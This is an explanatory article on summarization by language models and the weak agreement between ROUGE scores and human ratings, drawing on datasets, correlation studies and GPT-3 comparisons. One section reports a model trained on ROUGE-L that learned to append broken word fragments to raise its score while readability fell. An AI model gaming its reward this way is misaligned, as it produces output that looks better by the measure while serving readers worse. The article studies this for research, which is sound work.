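# How language models learned to summarize without a reliable automatic measure of quality

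## What summarization asks of a model, and why it is hard to score

Automatic summarization is the use of a computer program to turn a text into a shorter one that keeps the main information. The best programs for this are now language models, neural networks that learn to predict text and that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. As these models learned to summarize, researchers mostly tracked their progress with ROUGE, a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. Human readers often disagreed with those scores.

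Summaries come in two kinds. Take this invented news item:

> The town council of Penholt voted on Tuesday to close the harbour bridge for repairs. An inspection in March found rust in two of its six supports. The work will take five months and cost £2 million. Buses will use the coast road in the meantime, which adds about 20 minutes to the trip into town. Shop owners near the bridge said they expected to lose customers.

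An extractive summary copies sentences from the source: "The town council of Penholt voted on Tuesday to close the harbour bridge for repairs. The work will take five months and cost £2 million." An abstractive summary uses new wording: "A rusting bridge in Penholt will shut for five months, and nearby shops fear losing trade."

Extraction is the easier of the two, and most of the older research dealt with it. See, Liu and Manning (2017) point out in *Get To The Point* that copying whole sentences guarantees tolerable grammar and accuracy, but only an abstractive summary can paraphrase, generalize or use outside knowledge. Copied sentences can also lose the context they need. If a summary included only the second sentence of the Penholt item, the reader wouldn't know what "its six supports" belong to.

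### Many good answers, no answer key

A bus passenger might prefer a different summary: "Bus trips into Penholt will take about 20 minutes longer while the council repairs a bridge." It is accurate and useful, but it shares only four words with the abstractive summary above. Changing "five months" to "two months" in that earlier summary makes it false but leaves fifteen of its sixteen words the same. A summarization dataset pairs each source with a human-written reference summary, which it treats as the ideal answer. If the original version of the earlier summary is the reference, a program that scores summaries by shared words will rate the false summary far above the true one about the buses.

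See and colleagues give the example of a CNN article about smugglers who offered migrants discounts for bringing more passengers. Its reference summary read "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". "Smugglers profit from desperate migrants" would also be a valid summary, but its ROUGE score is zero. The articles in their dataset average 39 sentences, so there are many reasonable ways to pick three or four highlights, and even more when the summarizer can rephrase them. Translation is more constrained. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, observe that a translator is expected to lose nothing, and that source and translation line up almost word for word. A summarizer has to choose which small part of the source to keep.

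A reader who has the source can check a summary much better than the word-counting program can. The Penholt item gives the length of the repairs in its third sentence, so a reader can see within seconds that "two months" is wrong, without any reference summary. The OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about news, that anyone who reads the article will notice an inaccurate summary. Rereading the source helps less with judging omissions, because whether the shop owners belong in a one-sentence summary depends on who is going to read it.

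### Faithfulness, coverage and coherence

Researchers therefore ask people to judge several qualities separately. Faithfulness is how fully the source supports what the summary says. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes. Coherence is how well the parts of the summary fit together as a piece of writing.

The labels vary from study to study. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had people score summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, "consistency" (faithfulness), fluency and relevance. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, and coherence is how well they build on one another. Relevance is close to coverage, but Fabbri and colleagues also told their judges to mark down redundant or excess material. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) still uses nearly the same definitions of these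 four qualities in a prompt that has a language model do the scoring.

Stiennon and colleagues defined the points on their seven-point scale. For accuracy, their word for faithfulness, even a small unsupported detail limits a summary to 5, and a substantial one lowers it to 4. A summary gets 4 for coverage if it lacks at least one important piece of information that a reader needs to understand the situation. Raters can judge accuracy by checking the summary against the text, but to judge coverage they must decide what is important, and people differ about that. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) accordingly treats relevance as more subjective than faithfulness. When Fabbri and colleagues had three experts reconsider their scores in a second round after seeing one another's, the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

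The qualities can also conflict, because each added statement can improve coverage but may also introduce an error. Stiennon and colleagues give an example with two summaries of a Reddit post. A woman planning her wedding writes that her mother left when she was 14. She fears she will break down while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, who is coming along to help. She also describes trouble with her bridal party. In one summary, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether the bridal party can get things done. In the other, she expects to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law.

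Stiennon and colleagues judged the first summary inaccurate, since she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, but noted that it covers both of her worries. They judged the second entirely accurate but thought it missed the general sense of the post. Four raters (people paid to judge or compare summaries) chose the first and three chose the second. The researchers picked this pair from ten disputed ones because it clearly shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't show how often that conflict arises. In their written instructions, they ranked the qualities roughly by importance and acknowledged that there is no firm rule for trading one off against another.

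### Where the reference summaries came from

Training a neural network takes hundreds of thousands of examples, and commissioning that many summaries would have been very expensive. Researchers instead looked for summary-like text that people had already written for other purposes. Three collections of such text supply most of the evidence about how models learned to summarize.

| Dataset | Source text | Reference summary | Pairs | Summary length |
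|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | News article | The site's highlight bullets, joined together | 311,672 | 53 words on average |
| XSum | BBC article without its opening sentence | That opening sentence | 226,711 | 23 words on average |
| Reddit TL;DR, as Stiennon and colleagues filtered it | Forum post | The poster's own summary | 123,169 | 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) |

The CNN/Daily Mail dataset began as a reading test. Both news sites print a few bullet points with each article, and *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) turned these into fill-in-the-blank questions by removing one name at a time. In one question, the model had to use the article to identify the producer who would not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. A year later, Nallapati and colleagues put the names back, restored the bullets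 to their original order and treated the result as a multi-sentence summary.

Hermann and colleagues described the bullets as abstractive. *Newsroom* (2018), which introduced a rival dataset, found them strongly biased toward extraction. Both descriptions are partly right. See and colleagues counted only 1.3% of the sentences in the bullets as copied whole from the article, but about 83% of the individual words also appear there.

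Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) designed XSum to move away from copying. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, they collected BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each opens with a sentence, usually written by the article's author, that says what the story is about. They removed that sentence from the article and used it as the target summary. About 83% of the two-word sequences in these summaries do not appear in the rest of the article, compared with about 54% for CNN and the Daily Mail.

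The third dataset, TL;DR, is named after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read", which Reddit users put before a short version of their own post. The full collection holds about three million posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow. They also kept only summaries within a narrow range of lengths, so that length would have less influence on judgments of quality.

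None of these writers was trying to produce a model answer for a machine, and many of the references have defects as a result.

### Copying the first three sentences

Any summarizer should be compared with a simple baseline. For news, the usual choice is lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the source. For the Penholt item, it would include the vote, the rust, and the length and cost of the work, but leave out the buses and the shops. Lead-3 produces a decent summary without understanding the text because journalists put the most important information first.

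Lead-3 was hard to beat. On CNN/Daily Mail, it scored 40.3 on the version of ROUGE that counts single words, while See and colleagues' best abstractive model scored 39.5. ROUGE favours copied wording, which could explain that result, but expert readers liked lead-3 too. Fabbri and colleagues' three experts gave it 4.98 out of 5 for faithfulness and 4.14 for relevance. Only three of the twelve abstractive systems they rated did better on relevance.

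The baseline is strong only where the opening of the source summarizes the rest. On XSum, Narayan and colleagues copied a single opening sentence, to match the one-sentence references, and the score fell to 16.3. Even a program that could see the reference and pick the best-matching sentence in the article reached only 29.8. Human raters also judged simple extraction poor on Reddit posts, where people do not put the main point first. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit over news largely because a model that does well there has probably done more than copy.

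### How a model comes to write summaries

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The network processes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. Some models are trained on a variant of this task. Pegasus, a Google model built for summarization, was trained to regenerate important sentences that had been removed from documents, using the text that remained.

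Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, here pairs of source and summary. The model still predicts text token by token, but now it sees an article or post and has to predict the reference summary. This is again a problem because a source can have many good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues note that this training doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the reference summary.

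Prompting involves no training. The user gives the model the article and a request, such as "Summarize the article in three sentences", and the model continues the text. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the user first adds a few example articles with their summaries, and the model infers the pattern without any change to its parameters.

A model that has only been pretrained often handles a bare request badly, because the most likely continuation of a request is not always a response that fulfils it. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a story about a £140,000 handbag. The model wrote a paragraph that wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, then added a question about the article's main idea, as a school worksheet might. Instruction tuning addresses this problem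 by training the model to carry out many different tasks, each phrased as a plain-language request. Developers use either supervised fine-tuning on good responses or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 wrote a faithful, coherent summary of the same story.

### A skill that outran its measure

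Models became good at summarizing early. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on people's comparisons between summaries. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own about 65% of the time, after a correction for length. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues' raters judged an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model's summaries to be about as good as those of freelance writers hired for the study.

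ROUGE was little help in telling which of these summaries were good. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, ROUGE matched the raters' preferences about 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained on human comparisons, the figure fell to about 50%, the level of chance. The models must have learned what makes a good summary mainly from something else. The two obvious candidates are the enormous amount of human writing they learned to imitate and the human judgments that developers used to train some of them further.

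## How ROUGE scores a summary, and where it departs from human judgment

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, presented ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) as a software package. At the time, most summarization programs still worked by copying. Lin defined four versions, which count different units of shared text, and most papers now report two of them, ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L. A survey in *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of the summarization papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 used ROUGE.

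### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. If a word occurs three times in one text and twice in the other, it counts as shared twice. The program divides the number of shared n-grams in two ways:

- recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference summary
- precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the summary under test

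Recall alone would favour long summaries, since a program that printed the whole article would cover most of the reference's words. Papers therefore usually report F1, which is high only when both numbers are high:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L instead uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference, precision is the same length divided by the number of words in the summary, and F1 combines them as before. Scores range from 0 to 1, but most papers multiply them by 100, so lead-3's score of 40.3 on CNN/Daily Mail is an F1 of 0.403.

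Suppose the reference is "the council rejected the plan on monday". Here are the F1 scores of four possible summaries:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council approved the plan on monday (false) | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| councillors turned down the proposal this week (true) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| the council rejected the plan (true, but without the day) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
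| on monday the plan rejected the council (nonsense) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The false summary shares six of its seven words with the reference: "the" twice, "council", "plan", "on" and "monday". Both texts are seven words long, so recall and precision are both 6/7, or 0.86. Four of its six word pairs match, which gives a ROUGE-2 of 0.67. The true paraphrase shares only the word "the". The third summary, which repeats the reference without the day, gets a lower ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L than the false one. The fourth has a perfect ROUGE-1 because word order doesn't affect that score.

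ROUGE gives "rejected" no more weight than "on". Several researchers have built versions that accept synonyms or words of similar meaning, but Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, observe that none caught on. Accepting such words would raise the score of the paraphrase in the second row, but it would not lower the score of the false summary in the first.

It is easy to invent four sentences that ROUGE scores wrongly, but researchers use ROUGE to compare averages over hundreds or thousands of summaries. The errors could cancel out over that many cases, but finding out whether they do requires data.

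### Measuring agreement with people

To test how well ROUGE matches human judgment, researchers ask people to rate a set of summaries and then calculate the correlation between the ratings and the ROUGE scores. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the two rank the summaries in opposite order.

Researchers can measure how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings at two levels. A summary-level correlation shows whether individual summaries with higher ROUGE scores also get better ratings. A system-level correlation shows whether programs with higher average ROUGE scores over many articles also have higher average ratings. System-level correlations tend to be higher because averaging removes much of the noise. They are the ones a developer needs when choosing between two models, while catching bad summaries before customers see them requires a strong summary-level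 correlation.

Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Kendall's tau considers only their order. It takes every possible pair of systems and counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many in opposite orders:

- tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

If people rank four systems and ROUGE gives the same ranking with the top two swapped, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Tau can therefore be fairly high even when ROUGE ranks the wrong system first. When there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on three pairs in four.

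### Weaker agreement on newer summaries

Early tests of ROUGE used summaries from the Document Understanding Conference's shared summarization tasks, mostly from 2001 to 2003. Word-overlap scores did well on such summaries, and a 2015 re-test by Yvette Graham still found strong correlations with human judgment. Kryściński and colleagues doubted that this would hold for neural networks trained on CNN/Daily Mail. They took the outputs of 13 systems on 100 articles and had five people rate each summary for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence.

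Pearson's correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was at most 0.08 for any of the four qualities. The researchers suspected that noise in the individual scores was hiding a relationship, so they also compared how ROUGE and the ratings ranked the models. Kendall's tau was between 0.27 and 0.31, which means that the two rankings agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. ROUGE did better on the extractive systems alone, with a tau of 0.42 to 0.49, though there were only three of them. For the ten abstractive systems, tau was around 0.3.

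Kryściński and colleagues also read 200 summaries by abstractive models and found factual errors in 60 of them. One article described a teacher who tackled a 16-year-old gunman at a high school. In the model's summary, the teacher "opened fire on Monday morning". This is a real example of the first row of the table above. Nearly all the words belong in a good summary of the story, and word counting cannot detect that they are put together wrongly.

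A year later, Fabbri and colleagues compared 14 automatic scores, including ROUGE, with ratings from experts and crowd workers. According to *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), the expert ratings cover 1,700 summaries from 17 models. Most of the automatic scores had a low correlation with coherence and a weak or moderate one with relevance. The coherence result is easy to understand for ROUGE, because shuffling a summary's sentences would not change its ROUGE-1 and would hardly change its ROUGE-2.

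*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) proposed two changes to how researchers calculate these correlations, to better match how people use ROUGE. First, they computed each system's ROUGE score on the full test set, where earlier studies had used only the summaries that people had rated, and this made the estimates more precise. Second, they counted only pairs of systems whose scores were about as close as those that papers usually compare, because a correlation over all pairs includes many easy ones, in which one system is plainly better. On the close pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgment was near 0.

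Kryściński and colleagues examined ten abstractive models published in 2017 and 2018. All ten had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.5, and Lead-3 scored 40.2. If Deutsch and colleagues are right, the order of those models on a leaderboard gave almost no indication of which ones people would prefer.

By 2022 researchers generally took a gap of about five ROUGE points or more as a sign of a real difference in quality. They relied on Deutsch and colleagues and on a 2020 study by Bhandari and colleagues, *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*.

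### GPT-3: lower scores and better summaries

That rule of thumb came from models that had all learned from the same kind of reference summaries. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) tested it on an instruction-tuned GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) that, to their knowledge, had never been trained on the standard summarization datasets. They compared it with BRIO, which was fine-tuned on those datasets and had the best published results on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. They also included T0, which, like GPT-3, follows plain-language prompts, but which had been trained on many tasks, including the standard summarization datasets.

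GPT-3 might have seen the usual test articles during training, so the researchers collected new ones, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC, published between March and June 2022. They asked GPT-3 for three-sentence summaries of the CNN articles and one-sentence summaries of the BBC articles, to match the length of the reference summaries BRIO was trained on. They hired 60 crowd workers in the United States to judge the CNN summaries and 60 in Britain to judge the BBC summaries. Each worker judged summaries of five articles, so every article had three raters.

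The raters saw all three summaries, chose the best and the worst, with ties allowed, and gave their reasons in writing. Goyal and colleagues told them to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web, and deliberately did not define a good summary. On about 30% of the BBC articles, BRIO produced junk such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus", because its training articles had the first sentence removed and these articles were complete. The researchers replaced these outputs with better ones from BRIO where they could.

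The percentages in the table below show how often a majority of raters chose each system. The ROUGE-L scores come from 500 older articles in each dataset's test set.

| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC | ROUGE-L, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |

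On the BBC's articles, the raters ranked the systems in the exact reverse of their ROUGE order, a tau of −1, though there were only three. Goyal and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 7 ROUGE-L points lower on average. It trailed BRIO alone by 6.7 points on CNN, 11.1 on the Daily Mail and 20.4 on XSum, and all of these gaps exceed the five points that researchers had considered safe. GPT-3 even scored lower than earlier papers had reported for lead-3.

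A fourth dataset, Newsroom, helps to explain why. T0 had a higher ROUGE score than GPT-3 on CNN, the Daily Mail and XSum, but a slightly lower one on Newsroom, the only one of the four that T0 had not trained on. A model trained on thousands of a dataset's references learns which details they tend to include and how they phrase them. Its summaries then share more words with new references from that dataset, whether or not readers like that style. BRIO's CNN summaries copied heavily from the article and were full of names, dates and percentages, like the bullet-point references it had learned from. GPT-3's summaries gave fewer specifics and covered more of the story.

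One weakness of the study is that the raters judged different articles from the ones scored with ROUGE, although Goyal and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of GPT-3's summaries of the older articles. GPT-3 also wrote longer summaries, about 28 words to BRIO's 20 on the BBC articles, and some raters may have liked the extra detail, which could account for part of its lead. But length doesn't explain well why BRIO came last so often on the BBC articles, where the raters' usual complaint was misleading or incorrect information.

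The raters often disagreed. They unanimously chose GPT-3 on fewer than 30% of the articles, and on more than 60% at least one rater voted the runner-up best (BRIO for CNN, T0 for the BBC). Such varied preferences would be hard for any single score to match. But ROUGE and every other score in the study that relies on reference summaries also missed the raters' overall preference, ranking BRIO above GPT-3.

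### How much depends on the reference

Datasets usually have one reference summary per article, so a ROUGE score partly measures agreement with one writer's taste. People differ widely in what they would put in a summary. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five people agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article on average. When the researchers told them which three questions the summary should answer, that average rose to 1.4.

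*References Matter*, a paper by researchers from Munich and Utrecht, measures how this variety affects ROUGE. They used the 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles rated by Fabbri and colleagues, each of which has ten crowdsourced summaries as well as the original bullets. When they compared each human summary with the others for the same article, the average ROUGE-L was only 28.5 out of 100. For a typical article, the human summaries' ROUGE-1 scores spanned about 35 points, while the scores of all the models' outputs spanned fewer than 20. This comparison is rough because the two ranges come from slightly different sets of references.

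They then ranked 20 summarization systems by ROUGE, using one randomly chosen human summary per article as the reference, and repeated this 100 times with new choices. The average tau between two of these rankings was 0.51 for ROUGE-1 and about 0.62 for ROUGE-L. A tau of 0.51 means that two teams testing the same systems on the same articles, each with a reasonable set of references, would disagree about the order of about a quarter of the pairs of systems. A few pairs of ROUGE-1 rankings were slightly negatively correlated.

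Some other scores were steadier. METEOR, which also matches words but accepts synonyms and different endings, reached 0.76. BLEURT, a neural network trained on human judgments, reached 0.86. Although it was steadier, BLEURT often correlated less strongly than ROUGE with the ratings of individual summaries when there was only one reference.

Studies disagree on whether adding more references brings ROUGE closer to human judgment. *References Matter* found that it made the ROUGE rankings more stable and brought the scores closer to the expert ratings of older models. Kryściński and colleagues had found that correlations were slightly weaker with five or ten references than with one. Both studies took their extra references from the same crowdsourcing effort, so the results probably differ because of the ratings or the mix of systems.

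The Munich and Utrecht researchers hired three master's students to rate summaries that four large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, wrote of 48 documents in 12 genres. For these newer models, ROUGE correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings of individual summaries, and adding references left the correlation unchanged or slightly lower. Part of the reason may be that the summaries were all good, with little difference between them for ROUGE to measure. Every model's average rating was above 4 out of 5 on every quality.

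The official references are also a poor standard in some datasets. Kryściński and colleagues found obvious defects in about 4% of the references in the CNN/Daily Mail test set. One, about the footballer Michael Carrick, ends with a link to a story about a Christmas party. *References Matter* also scored the original bullet-point references against the ten crowdsourced summaries, as if a system had written them. On nearly every measure based on word overlap, the references scored lower than all the models they had been used to grade.

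### Where word counting still works

Most of this evidence comes from news. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, compared 14 automatic scores with human ratings on seven datasets, which also include scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. Their abstract describes the correlations of ROUGE and similar scores as weak or negative. The detailed results are more mixed. These are the taus for ROUGE-L:

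| Dataset | Faithfulness | Coverage | Coherence or clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 23 models (SummEval) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Scientific papers (Arxiv) | 0.39 | 0.33 | – |
| Government reports (GovReport) | −0.06 | 0.55 | – |
| Reddit posts (TLDR) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| News, one model (QAGS-XSUM) | −0.02 | – | – |
| News, one model (QAGS-CNN/DM) | 0.30 | – | – |
| Patents (PatentSumEval) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

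Most of the clearly negative correlations came from scores other than ROUGE. BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation, had a tau of −0.61 for faithfulness on scientific papers. ROUGE-L was a fair guide to faithfulness in one news dataset and to coverage in government reports, but it was useless for faithfulness in those reports, and a developer could hardly have predicted where it would work. It is also unclear what these numbers measure. Nguyen and colleagues focus on evaluation without reference summaries and do not specify which text they used for the ROUGE comparison, so the scores may reflect overlap with the source itself.

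The patent figures are among the highest in the table, which Nguyen and colleagues sensibly attribute to the importance of exact wording in patents. Replacing a technical term with a near-synonym can change the legal scope of a claim, so a good summary needs to keep the original terms. But the sample is too small for the figures to be statistically significant, and an earlier study from the same group shows how such figures can mislead. In *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had people rate five systems' summaries of 30 patents. The tau between ROUGE-1 and the accuracy ratings was 0.8, which means that the two measures ordered nine of the ten pairs of systems the same way.

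ROUGE ranked the weaker systems correctly but got the tenth pair, the top two, in the wrong order. XLNet, an older model, had the highest ROUGE-1 score, at 0.52, and GPT-3.5 came second with 0.43. The raters strongly preferred GPT-3.5, giving it an overall score of 4.45 out of 5, compared with 2.47 for XLNet. According to the 2026 study, XLNet mostly copied long phrases and whole sentences, which produces a lot of overlap but makes the text hard to read.

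The strongest recent result in favour of counting words comes from *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study of "highlights", short selling points that a language model writes from a hotel's description for the travel site trivago. About 20 reliable raters marked whether each of 120 highlights contained an error. The researchers then counted how many of each highlight's words also appeared in the description. Fewer raters reported errors in highlights with more overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.63. ROUGE-L, also calculated against the description, had a correlation of between 0.38 and 0.56, depending on whether the researchers used precision, recall or F1.

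Only one of the more sophisticated methods that Schmidtová and colleagues highlight did better, a recent neural network that predicts whether one text follows from another. It reached 0.67, while an older network of the same type reached 0.08. The researchers therefore recommend word overlap as a solid option that takes little compute when nothing better is available.

Unlike the word counting that failed with GPT-3, this method compares the summary with its source, so it has no single writer's taste to match and tests only faithfulness. An invented detail tends to bring in words that the source lacks. For example, one highlight that the researchers used to check whether raters were paying attention described views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. But the method would probably miss a dropped "not", because the highlight would still overlap almost completely with the source.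 It also doesn't measure whether a summary covers the important points, which is a small loss for one-line advertisements but would be a large one for news.

### Training a model to raise its ROUGE score

ROUGE's faults become more serious when a model is trained to maximize it, rather than only evaluated with it, because the model will learn whatever raises the score. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model this way on CNN/Daily Mail in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*.

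Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes any departure from the reference, even a harmless change in the order of sentences. ROUGE is a little less strict about order, which gave Paulus and colleagues a good reason to optimize for it. But the score changes in jumps when a word changes, and the usual training method needs smooth changes, so they used reinforcement learning instead.

For each article the model writes two summaries. In the first it picks the most probable word at every step. In the second it draws words at random according to their probabilities. The program computes the ROUGE-L of both, and training minimizes this quantity:

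- (ROUGE-L of the first summary − ROUGE-L of the random one) × log-probability of the random one

Training makes the random summary more probable if it has the higher ROUGE-L, because the bracket is then negative, and less probable if it has the lower one. Over many articles, the model shifts towards wording that scores highly.

Paulus and colleagues trained one model by imitation alone, a second on ROUGE-L, starting from the first, and a third on a weighted mix of both objectives. For 100 test articles, five crowd workers then rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had produced it.

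| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points but lowered readability from 6.76 to 4.18. Relevance fell as well. The most common fault was a string of broken sentences at the end. A summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button begins well enough, then ends with "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It has a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, while the imitation model's summary of the same story, which is clumsy and partly wrong but made mostly of sentences, has 41.6. Stray fragments probably raise the score because each is another chance to match a word in the reference, and ROUGE doesn't penalize bad grammar. When the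 researchers trained on ROUGE-2 instead, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

The mixed version beat pure imitation on all three ROUGE scores and both human ratings, so the ROUGE signal was useful as long as imitation kept the sentences intact. But it scored highest of the three versions only on ROUGE-2, and by just 0.07 points. The version trained on ROUGE-L alone scored highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. In their abstract, Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 41.16 for "our model", an improvement on the previous best, and add that people judged its summaries to be of higher quality. The 41.16 came from the version trained on ROUGE-L alone, which the raters found the hardest to read. The mixed version, which they liked best, scored 39.87.

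## Learning to summarize by imitating human text

Imitation trains a model to predict text written by people. It kept the sentences readable in Paulus and colleagues' mixed model. It uses no score for the quality of a summary, not even a flawed one like ROUGE. Even so, by the end of 2019 it had produced models whose news summaries raters liked at least as much as the reference summaries.

### The likelihood loss

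Take the Penholt news item again, with this reference summary: "A rusting bridge in Penholt will shut for five months, and nearby shops fear losing trade." The training program gives the model the news item and looks up the probability that the model assigns to "A" as the first word. It then adds "A" to the input, looks up the probability of "rusting", and continues like this to the end. (Real models work with tokens, but whole words make the example easier to follow.) The loss for this pair is:

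- loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of the reference's first word, p₂ that of its second, and so on. A word with a probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the total loss over all the pairs in the dataset. Researchers call this maximum-likelihood training because minimizing the loss makes the references as probable as possible.

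Learning by imitation doesn't require anyone to define a good summary. The model doesn't write summaries during training, so there are none to grade. The program only needs the next word of the reference summary, which the dataset supplies.

The formula also shows why imitation treats invented facts and synonyms alike. The loss measures how improbable the reference's words were under the model, regardless of what the model would have written instead. Suppose the model gives the reference's word "shut" a probability of 0.2 and "close" 0.8, and three words later gives the reference's word "five" 0.2 and "two" 0.8. Each adds 1.61 to the loss, although "close" would be a harmless synonym and "two months" would be false. The model can still learn to get the number right, because the article contains it and using it lowers the loss. But training puts no more weight on the number than on the choice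 of verb, and a wrong name can add less to the loss than an unusual adjective.

Stiennon and colleagues list two further problems. The loss rewards a model for giving some probability to every human-written summary in the dataset, including the bad ones. In training, the model also always predicts the next word from the earlier words of the human summary, while in use it has to continue from its own. After an early mistake, it is continuing a kind of text that was absent from its training.

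They also tested whether raters preferred the summaries to which a model gave higher probability, using pairs written by the same 6.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on Reddit posts. Raters preferred the more probable summary in 54% of pairs. Agreement with raters was slightly higher for ROUGE, and two raters agreed with each other on 71% of pairs. Length explains part of the model's low agreement with raters. Each extra word lowers a summary's probability, so the shorter summary was the more probable one in about three pairs out of four, while raters chose the longer one slightly more often.

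### Summaries in ordinary web text

Supervised fine-tuning applies the loss only to the words of the summary, while pretraining applies it to every token in a huge collection of text, some of which contains summaries. When a long post ends with "TL;DR" and a one-line summary, a model can predict that line well only if it has identified the main point of the post.

Radford, Wu and colleagues put this more formally in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. The fine-tuning loss is the pretraining loss restricted to part of the text, so a model that reached the lowest possible pretraining loss would also have the lowest possible loss on the summaries. No real model reaches that minimum, and the researchers wanted to know how much of the skill a model would learn while approaching it. They trained GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model released in 2019, on about eight million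 web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted. These pages also contained natural demonstrations of other tasks, such as translation. In one, a man says he hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum".

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2's ability to summarize by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of CNN/Daily Mail articles. The model generated 100 tokens after each article, sampling each from the two most probable, and the first three sentences were used as the summary. The paper also tested the model without the added text.

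| Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 40.38 | 17.66 | 36.62 |
| Older neural network, trained on the dataset | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 29.34 | 8.27 | 26.58 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 28.78 | 8.63 | 25.52 |
| GPT-2 without a prompt | 21.58 | 4.03 | 19.47 |

GPT-2's summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, and lower on ROUGE-2. ROUGE gives higher scores to copied sentences and to models trained on the dataset, so it underrates GPT-2, but the summaries didn't look much better when read. Radford and colleagues found that they often focused on the end of the article and confused details, such as how many cars had crashed or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. They considered the model far from usable in practice.

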